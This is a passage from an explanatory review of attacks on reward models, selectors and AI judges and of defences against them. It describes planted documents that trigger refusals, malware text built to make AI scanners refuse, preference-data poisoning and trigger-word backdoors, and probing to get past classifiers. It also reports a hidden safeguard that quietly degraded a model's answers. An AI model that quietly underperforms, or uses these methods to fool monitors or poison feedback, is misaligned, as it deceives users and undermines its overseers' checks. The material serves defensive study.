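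An outsider needs less access if the system reads documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, in which one planted document makes the language model refuse certain questions. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes documents that get a similar result by triggering the model's guardrails.

Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malicious code that opened with text resembling a request about weapons, which was meant to make AI scanners refuse the file before they reported the malware. In Cohen's tests, Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model identified the malware. The security company ESET found the same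 trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

Neither source shows that the trick got malware past a victim's scanner. It would work only if the scanner treated the safeguard's mistaken refusal as a sign that the file was safe.

None of these studies tested a reward model, and the effect on a reward model would depend on how the product uses its scores. In the bank example, if planted text lowered every score by three points, a threshold filter with a cut-off of 2 would reject all four candidates, but best-of-N would still select the same candidate.

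### The cost of generating again

If the system generates a new candidate after each rejection, false blocks also increase computing costs. Suppose each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others. The first candidate to pass is number k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1)·p, so the average number generated is

1·p + 2·(1 − p)·p + 3·(1 − p)²·p + … = 1/p

If the selector accepts each candidate with probability p = 0.9, the system generates 1.1 candidates per query on average. If p = 0.05, it generates 20, or 18 times as many. An attacker whose planted text lowers p from 0.9 to 0.05 on only 5% of queries raises the average across all queries from 1.1 to 2.1.

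Developers can limit the number of attempts, but more queries then end without an answer. With at most m attempts, the average number of candidates is

(1 − (1 − p)^m) / p

For p = 0.05 and m = 10, the average is 8.0 candidates per query, and 60% of queries get no answer. Lowering the limit to three reduces the average to 2.9 but leaves 86% of queries without an answer. Ordinary best-of-N avoids this problem because it always generates N candidates, whatever their scores.

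If a reviewer writes out its reasoning, an attacker can also make a single decision take much more computation. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues planted text that made such reviewers write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. They developed the text on one public guard model, and it also worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In tests on a coding agent, planted text also led to false high-risk ratings that would have blocked legitimate work.

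A time or length limit doesn't fully solve this. If the system allows an action when the review reaches the limit unfinished, the attacker may get a harmful action through. If the system blocks the action instead, the attacker has denied service. An ordinary reward model is less exposed because it computes a score without writing any reasoning.

### How a rating changes what gets selected

Outsiders can also influence a selector more slowly, through user feedback. Chai's selector, for example, learned from users' clicks. Suppose a company that handles refund claims wants the bank's chatbot to recommend it. The company's accomplices ask about disputed charges, then upvote answers that mention the company and downvote the rest.

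The developers later collect these ratings, pair an upvoted answer with a downvoted answer to the same prompt, and label the upvoted one the winner. Training on the pair raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and shifts the scores of similar answers to other prompts in the same direction. If an answer recommending the company used to score 1.9 and an ordinary answer 2.6, a relative change of 0.8 points is enough to reverse their order. Best-of-N would then give the recommendation to honest customers too, as long as the language model includes such an answer among the candidates.

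The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how many ratings this takes. If the network can learn one kind of comparison separately from all others, the training penalty is smallest when

r(a) − r(b) = ln(n_a / n_b)

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of labels that favour each kind of answer. If honest users prefer the ordinary answer by 90 labels to 10, the attacker needs more than 80 hostile labels to reverse the ranking. On a rare subject where the honest labels are split 9 to 1, nine are enough. In a collection of 100,000 labels, nine is less than 0.01%.

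Real reward models don't learn each comparison separately, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show that the poisoned share of the whole collection can be misleading, because honest ratings about cooking do little to correct malicious ratings about disputed charges.

### Poisoning the reward model and poisoning the generator

An attacker can teach a reward model a bad preference with much less poisoned data than it takes to change a language model trained with that reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people labelling answers. The attacker adds a secret trigger word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better, aiming to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

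The researchers simulated this by changing a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the less harmful answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to make the reward model prefer the more harmful answer in most pairs with the trigger. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack, because accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

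The researchers then used the poisoned reward models to train language models. The backdoor appeared reliably in these models only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% if training lasted twice as long or the attacker targeted a single subject, such as murder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise notes that preference labels affect the final language model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict.

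A runtime selector lacks this extra layer of protection because the poisoned scores directly determine which candidate the user receives. An attack too weak to change the language model could therefore still change the product's answers. However, the selector can only pick a harmful candidate if the language model writes one, which a well-trained model may rarely do.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how the two models interact. The attacker wants more answers that praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. The attacker adds whole comparisons, including the answers themselves, and so has more control than someone who only rates answers. The poisoned comparisons made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another.

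Averaged over the targets, the poisoned reward models preferred the planted kind of answer to a good ordinary answer 80% to 95% of the time. Reward models trained on clean data did so 14% to 31% of the time on one collection and 62% to 67% on the other, so poisoning raised the rate less on the second collection. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons again barely changed.

The researchers had also poisoned the examples that taught the language model to write answers. To separate the effects, they let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's candidates. It picked answers that mentioned the target much less often than the poisoned reward model did. It picked few such answers unless most of the candidates mentioned the target, so a clean selector can partly hide the language model's poisoning.

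In the opposite case, where only the selector is poisoned, the attack depends on how often the language model mentions the target by itself. The researchers estimate that more than about 5.3% of candidates would have to mention it. They used 32 candidates per prompt, so at that rate about 83% of batches would contain at least one mention. With four candidates, about 20% would. Generating more candidates therefore helps this attacker, as it did in the rare-flaw example.

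### What ordinary users can do with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only a normal user's access. They can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but the model writes every answer. The attacker gets the model to sometimes state a falsehood, then upvotes the answers that contain it.

The researchers simulated the resulting data and used it to train language models with 7 billion parameters. When 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned, the model chose a false claim about a made-up animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data, which fits the calculation above if the ordinary examples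 concern other subjects.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. The false claims about the animal and the news had little effect at the usual amounts of poisoned data. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model repeated the false content in only 16% of answers. Teaching it an insecure programming habit worked better, and the habit appeared in 60% of its solutions. It may be easier to push models towards something they can already write than towards a new claim.

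This study trained the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model, so the results do not show how many votes it would take to change a selector. The multiple-choice results may be the closest comparison, since a selector also chooses among existing answers, but nobody has established that they apply to selectors.

Some selectors have no preference labels to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this is true of training with rule-based rewards. A coding tool that selects programs with fixed tests would also be safe from hostile votes, though not from flaws in the tests.

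### Evidence from real products

Researchers have shown these poisoning attacks only in the laboratory, on language models with at most 13 billion parameters. They did not poison a live product or retrain a runtime selector on votes from real users. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels for quality.

An accident at OpenAI shows that user ratings can affect a major product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept this behaviour in check. Its standard evaluations and A/B tests had looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. No attacker was involved, and the ratings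 changed the language model rather than a selector.

Attacks on feedback are well documented in older scoring systems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The article does not report how far the attacks shifted the filter.

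Other attackers use feedback to get good content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. A company could try the same against a competitor by downvoting every answer that recommends it. If the selector learned from those votes, it would start rejecting good answers without any planted text in the prompt.

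## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make the scorer harder to fool, limit the damage when someone fools it, or make its weaknesses harder to find. The strongest test of any defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Researchers have tested many published defences only against attacks that already existed.

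### Retraining on answers that fool the scorer

Bukharin and colleagues developed their attack on reward models, described earlier, as the first half of a defence, Adv-RM. It trains a language model to write answers y that maximise

R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y)

where R₁ is the target reward model's score and R₂ is a second reward model's score. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model rates very low. The answer must also beat the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, or the attacker earns much less.

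The researchers keep only the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one, as the rejected answer, with a good ordinary answer as the preferred one, so nobody has to label the pairs. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs worsened the language models trained with the reward model, perhaps because the bad answers were too alike. The researchers retrained only models with 8 billion parameters, so they did not show that the method repairs the three much larger models they had attacked.

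The reported compute for Adv-RM is 672 GPU hours, three times the 224 hours for ordinary RLHF. Most of those 224 hours go to training a language model, which a team that only needs a selector can skip. Without that step, two rounds of Adv-RM take 480 GPU hours, 15 times the 32 hours it took to train one reward model. That is only two and a half days on a machine with eight GPUs, and the finished selector runs as fast as one trained without Adv-RM.

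The test was adaptive in a limited sense, because the researchers trained a new attacker against each new reward model. But they used the same method every time, and it can't find answers that both reward models overrate.

The study also suggests that a deployed selector could discard any candidate on which two reward models disagree by an extreme amount, though this would require scoring every candidate twice. On ordinary answers, disagreement between the models was almost unrelated to quality (a correlation of −0.05). On the attacker's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a useful sign of a bad answer. Nobody tested this check against an attacker who was trying to fool both models.

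### Training against several attacks at once

In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues reported a defence that combines several kinds of training. They changed every training answer slightly in a randomly chosen way, such as adding a typo, swapping a token or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalised the model if the changed answer outscored the original. They also shifted the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increased the model's training error, so the model also trained on inputs that no actual text would produce.

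They then attacked the retrained reward model, which has 3 billion parameters, with the same searches as before.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Replacement tokens chosen using the weights | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible replacement words | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
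| One unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

The averages count each failed attempt as 512 steps, the most the researchers allowed. Benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

The third row is the most informative because plausible replacement words were the only attack left out of the training, and they still succeeded almost every time. Training against one attack can also leave a model open to a very different one. For example, training only on swapped tokens barely changed how often an unrelated sentence raised a reward model's score. Adv-RM's success against its own attack is therefore weak evidence that it would resist others.

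The training did raise the average number of scores that the attack with plausible words needed, from roughly 12,000 to 21,000. The increase matters little to an attacker who has downloaded the model, but quite a lot to one who has to query a product that limits requests.

### Editing the last layer

A developer who finds a specific flaw in a reward model may want to fix it without retraining. HARVE, the editing method that Liu and colleagues published with their benchmark of flawed answers, changes only the reward head, the small output layer that produces the score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. The reward head multiplies each number by the matching weight in a second list, w, and adds the results, so the score is w·h.

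For each kind of flaw, the researchers take the training pairs in which the model wrongly preferred the flawed answer. They subtract the good answer's h from the flawed answer's h and average the differences, which gives a direction v that the model wrongly rewards. If P projects onto all the directions they want to remove, the new weights are

w_new = w − α·P·w

For each of these directions v, w_new·v = (1 − α)·(w·v). If flawed answers of one kind led by 2 points on average in those pairs, α = 1 removes the lead and α = 1.25 puts those answers half a point behind. This explains why the researchers chose values above 1 for all eight reward models they edited.

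On test pairs from the targeted categories, the models scored the good answer higher about 62% of the time before the edit and 86% afterwards. Ordinary retraining on the same examples reached only about 70%. The edit needs no retraining and does not slow the selector down. The researchers had about 160 examples, roughly 20 for each kind of flaw.

However, the edit can make other rankings worse. Three of the eight models did worse in the untargeted categories, by up to 1.9 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, average accuracy rose for seven models, but the researchers had used that benchmark to help choose α. One model's accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics questions fell from 36% to 29%.

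Liu and colleagues did not test HARVE against an adaptive attack, nor did they test the edited models as selectors. The formula suggests a possible attack, because when α is above 1, moving in the opposite direction to the old flaw raises the score. A model edited to stop favouring answers without caveats might start to favour answers with needless ones.

### Judges that reason

A language model used as a judge can reason before it decides, which an ordinary reward model can't do. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, published by OpenAI in January 2025, reports attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with varying amounts of reasoning. More reasoning usually made the attacks less successful. In many tests the success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had no training against those attacks.

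However, extra reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could look for a version of the request that the rules seemed to allow. The researchers also described attacks that made a model reason less, or made it reason at length unproductively.

This suggests that reasoning helps a selector most when the judge has a clear question to answer, such as whether an action matches the user's instruction, rather than a much vaguer one, such as which answer people would prefer. However, the two models are old, and OpenAI did not test them as judges choosing among candidates. In the earlier experiment with very short answers, reasoning and voting helped a large Qwen judge but made a small one easier to fool.

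The judge's reasoning can also take more compute than writing the answers. If each of eight candidates has 250 tokens and the judge writes 1,000 tokens about each, the answers total 2,000 tokens and the judge's reasoning totals 8,000. Planted text that makes the judge reason for longer, as in the attacks described earlier, increases the compute further.

### Separating safety from quality

If a system adds a safety score to a quality score, high quality can make up for low safety. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety and 1 for quality, while a well-written phishing email scores −3 and 6. The email totals 3 and the refusal totals 2, so the system selects the email. A guard model that acts as a separate gate blocks any output it classifies as forbidden, regardless of the quality score.

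The gate will still make mistakes, and their effect depends on where the gate is placed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack prompt makes an average of four out of eight candidates harmful, and the ranker always prefers harmful answers. The gate misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent.

| Design | Harmful answer delivered on attack prompt | No answer on attack prompt | No answer on ordinary prompt |
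|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate removes candidates, then ranker picks | 18% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| Ranker picks, then gate checks the winner | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| System returns nothing if the gate flags any candidate | 0.2% | 99.5% | 15% |

Putting the gate first gives every harmful candidate a separate chance to get through, much like resampling until something passes, whereas checking only the winner gives the attacker one chance per query. The last design refuses the prompt if any candidate is flagged, which is very safe but blocks about one ordinary prompt in seven. If the gate either caught every harmful candidate for a prompt or missed them all, all three designs with a gate would fail about 5% of the time.

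A good ranker therefore still matters behind a gate. When Wachi and colleagues tested the design in the second row, switching reward models roughly halved the share of harmful answers. Developers can also use fewer candidates, and HedgeTune can help them choose how many to use for ordinary prompts.

The safer designs work only if the system is allowed to return no answer. Rho and Lee's cut-off greatly reduced unacceptable answers, but they did not test it against an attacker, and a system that refuses easily would help an attacker who wants to deny service.

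A fallback reduces the harm from refusals. Anthropic argues that Claude Fable 5's fallback to an older model is far better for the user than a refusal. A bank could pass the question to an employee. False blocks also become less useful to an attacker, because the user still gets an answer. However, the attacker can still force the product to use a weaker model or a more expensive employee.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the selector

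In web-agent experiments, Wu and colleagues lowered attack success by 11 to 12 percentage points by keeping the hostile caption away from the selector. This is the clearest measurement of how well isolation works.

Isolation limits what the selector can check. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest blue kettle under $50. An isolated selector might receive only that request and a proposed action, "add item 4417 to the basket, $39". It could reject an action that sends money to a stranger or exceeds the budget, but it couldn't check whether the kettle is blue or whether a cheaper one exists, because that information is on a page it isn't allowed to read. Isolation therefore works better against hijacked actions than against false information about products.

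Developers can recover some of that information by having ordinary software extract specific fields, such as a price or a product code, and pass only those to the selector. A number leaves an attacker little room to write instructions, but a seller can still enter a false value.

An attacker can also still reach an isolated selector through the agent. Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that usually succeeded even though the reviewer was isolated. Isolation removes the most direct way to influence a selector, but it can't make a hijacked agent's proposals trustworthy.

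### Making probes expensive

The easiest way to slow down an attacker's search is to stop showing scores, because the attacker learns far less per query from the winning answer alone. This mainly hurts people who find the score useful, such as programmers deciding whether to check an agent's work. Withholding scores does nothing if the attacker can download the selector. Attacks can also succeed without scores, as when the UK AI Security Institute got past leading classifiers knowing only whether they blocked each input.

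Rate limits slow a search. At 100 queries a day, 10,000 probes take 100 days from one account, but one day from 100 accounts. A provider can make extra accounts harder to keep by flagging suspicious probes and closing accounts that collect too many flags.

If the provider flags half of an attacker's probes and closes an account after three flags, each account lasts 3/0.5 = 6 probes on average, so 10,000 probes would need about 1,700 accounts. At $20 per subscription, these would cost about $34,000. The defence is much weaker if the attacker can avoid being flagged.

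| Share of probes that the provider flags | Average probes per account | Accounts needed for 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | about 1,700 |
| 5% | 60 | about 170 |
| 0.5% | 600 | about 17 |

An attacker with a surrogate can reduce the number of probes and the share that look suspicious. Under best-of-N, developers may have nothing to flag unless they run a guard model on every candidate, including the rejected ones.

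Bans also hurt innocent users. If a system wrongly flags one query in 2,000, an average user gets three flags after 6,000 queries, which could take a few months of heavy use. But some users would be flagged far more often. A biologist whose work triggers the system on one query in ten would reach three flags and lose the account after about 30 queries. Letting old flags expire would help the average user much more than the biologist, who would need a human review or a special type of account.

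The provider can also look for related queries, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one request spread over many accounts, but it has to store queries to do this. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. It said it would log all human access to the data and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Storing the traffic reduces everyone's privacy, and 30 days of records would contain only part of a search that an attacker spread over several months.

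Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. It has not published figures on how many attackers its monitoring catches or how many innocent users' accounts it closes.

Similar limits could help against poisoned feedback. In the earlier example, nine hostile labels were enough to cancel out the honest ones on a rare subject. If each account can contribute only one label on a subject, the attacker needs nine accounts instead of one. That is a small obstacle, so the system would also need a minimum number of labels or a human check before feedback on a rare subject influences the selector.

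### A test of defences against copying

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten defences against attackers who copy a language model by training on its answers. The benchmark does not include a selector, but three of the defences rely only on incoming queries, so a provider could use them to protect a selector.

These detectors check queries in batches of 50 for patterns that differ from ordinary traffic. The researchers tested them on two attacks with 1,000 queries each. One attack, SeqKD, drew its queries from a large collection made up mostly of real chatbot prompts. The other, QEDKS, started with three questions and generated the rest from templates and follow-up questions.

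| Detector | Ordinary-looking queries flagged (SeqKD) | Generated queries flagged (QEDKS) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Two detectors caught every batch of generated queries, but no detector caught more than one of the 20 ordinary-looking batches. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the researchers measured them on only four batches. PRADA's 25% rate reflects a single false alarm, and a detector that raised false alarms on half of all harmless batches would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in four.

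How well this protects a selector would depend on what the attacker sends. An attacker looking for the decision boundary may send many versions of one prompt, which resemble the generated queries and should be easier to notice. Training a surrogate on winning answers to ordinary prompts would look much more like the attack that went undetected.

The other seven defences were not reliable alternatives. Three changed the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. The largest effect was a fall in one copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%, and the same defence slightly improved another copy. Accuracy is a crude measure of copying here because the copies began as capable models. In a separate set of tests, one attack produced copies with 60.7% accuracy using 100 queries and 60.5% using 10,000.

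Three more defences hid a statistical signal in the answers so that a company could later prove someone had trained on them. The signal often failed to carry over into the copy. One detector also gave strong evidence of copying, with a p-value below 0.0000001, for a model trained on answers with no signal. The last defence compared suspected copies with the original after training, and more than half the time it scored official models that were not copies above real copies.

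Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who paraphrased the marked answers or translated them into French and back before training on them. This weakened one signal but made the copies much less faithful to the original. That signal had already been too weak to count as evidence, so the test was easier for the attackers than it might seem.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

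Attackers learn less when they can't see that a safeguard has acted, but honest users can't see it either. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests to help develop the most advanced AI models. Unlike the model's other classifiers, this one made Fable 5's own answer less useful without telling the user.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't.

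Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect their market position. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering others.

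The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. The company explained, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said that robust safeguards take time to build, whereas hidden ones can target requests more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now considered this the wrong trade-off. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

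In effect, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin. Attackers who can see exactly when it acts can approach the boundary one small change at a time, so the boundary has to be further from anything dangerous. The safeguard then acts on more harmless requests. The argument makes sense, but Anthropic gave no measurements of how much wider the margin had to be or how much hiding the safeguard had slowed attackers.

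Secrecy also creates a practical problem that the false-positive rate does not measure. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or a deliberate restriction, so even someone whose requests never triggered the safeguard has reason to doubt the results. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, which makes it harder for the developer to correct its errors. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether.

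Best-of-N never shows users the losing candidates. This is easy to justify when the system is built to return its best answer, but harder if a hidden safety gate removes the useful candidates and the user gets a vague one that appears to be the model's best effort. A developer could tell users when a safety gate has changed the result without showing the scores, the losing candidates or the exact rule. Each notice would still give an attacker up to one bit of information, so the developer would also need to limit probing.

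Anthropic's new design also gives a reason for the refusal when it flags a request made through its programming interface. This helps honest developers fix their software, but it could help an attacker work out which classifier to avoid.

### How the defences compare

The effects in this table come from different tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Defence | What it mainly stops | Effect | Cost | Adaptive attack? |
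|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Strange answers that one scorer overrates and another doubts | Its own attack failed after two rounds | About 15 times the computing to train the scorer | Partly, with the same method used each time |
| Combined adversarial training | Typos, swapped tokens and unrelated sentences | Success of simple edits fell from 93% to 63%, but plausible words still worked 97% of the time | 0.4 points of accuracy, plus extra training | Yes, the searches used the defended model's scores or weights |
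| HARVE | Known kinds of flawed answer | Correct preferences rose from 62% to 86% in targeted categories | Small losses on some other subjects | No |
| Longer reasoning by a judge | Attacks on tasks with clear rules | Attack success often fell towards zero | More computing and delay for each decision | Yes, and some attacks on the reasoning worked |
| Separate safety gate | Harmful answers with high quality scores | Harmful answers fell from 99.6% to 5% or 18% in the invented example | Some false blocks and a second model to run | Yes for guard models, but not for this combination |
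| Returning nothing | Delivery of the least bad answer | 70% fewer unacceptable answers in one test | More unanswered questions | No |
| Isolation | Outsiders' text aimed at the selector | Attack success of 25–26% instead of 36–38% | The selector can't check facts in the text it doesn't see | Yes, one attack beat a deployed system 80% of the time |
| Withholding scores | Fast searches and cheap copying | At most 0.92 bits per query instead of 26.6 | Users lose a helpful signal | Yes for classifiers, where block notices alone were enough |
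| Rate limits and bans | Long searches on the live product | About 1,700 accounts for 10,000 probes in the example | Wrongly closed accounts and stored user data | No published test |
| Query detectors | Copying with unusual queries | Caught 0–100% of attack batches | Uncertain rate of false alarms | Not designed as one, but ordinary-looking queries escaped |
| Hidden decisions | Searches that rely on block notices | No published measurement | Loss of trust, and errors that users can't report | No published test |
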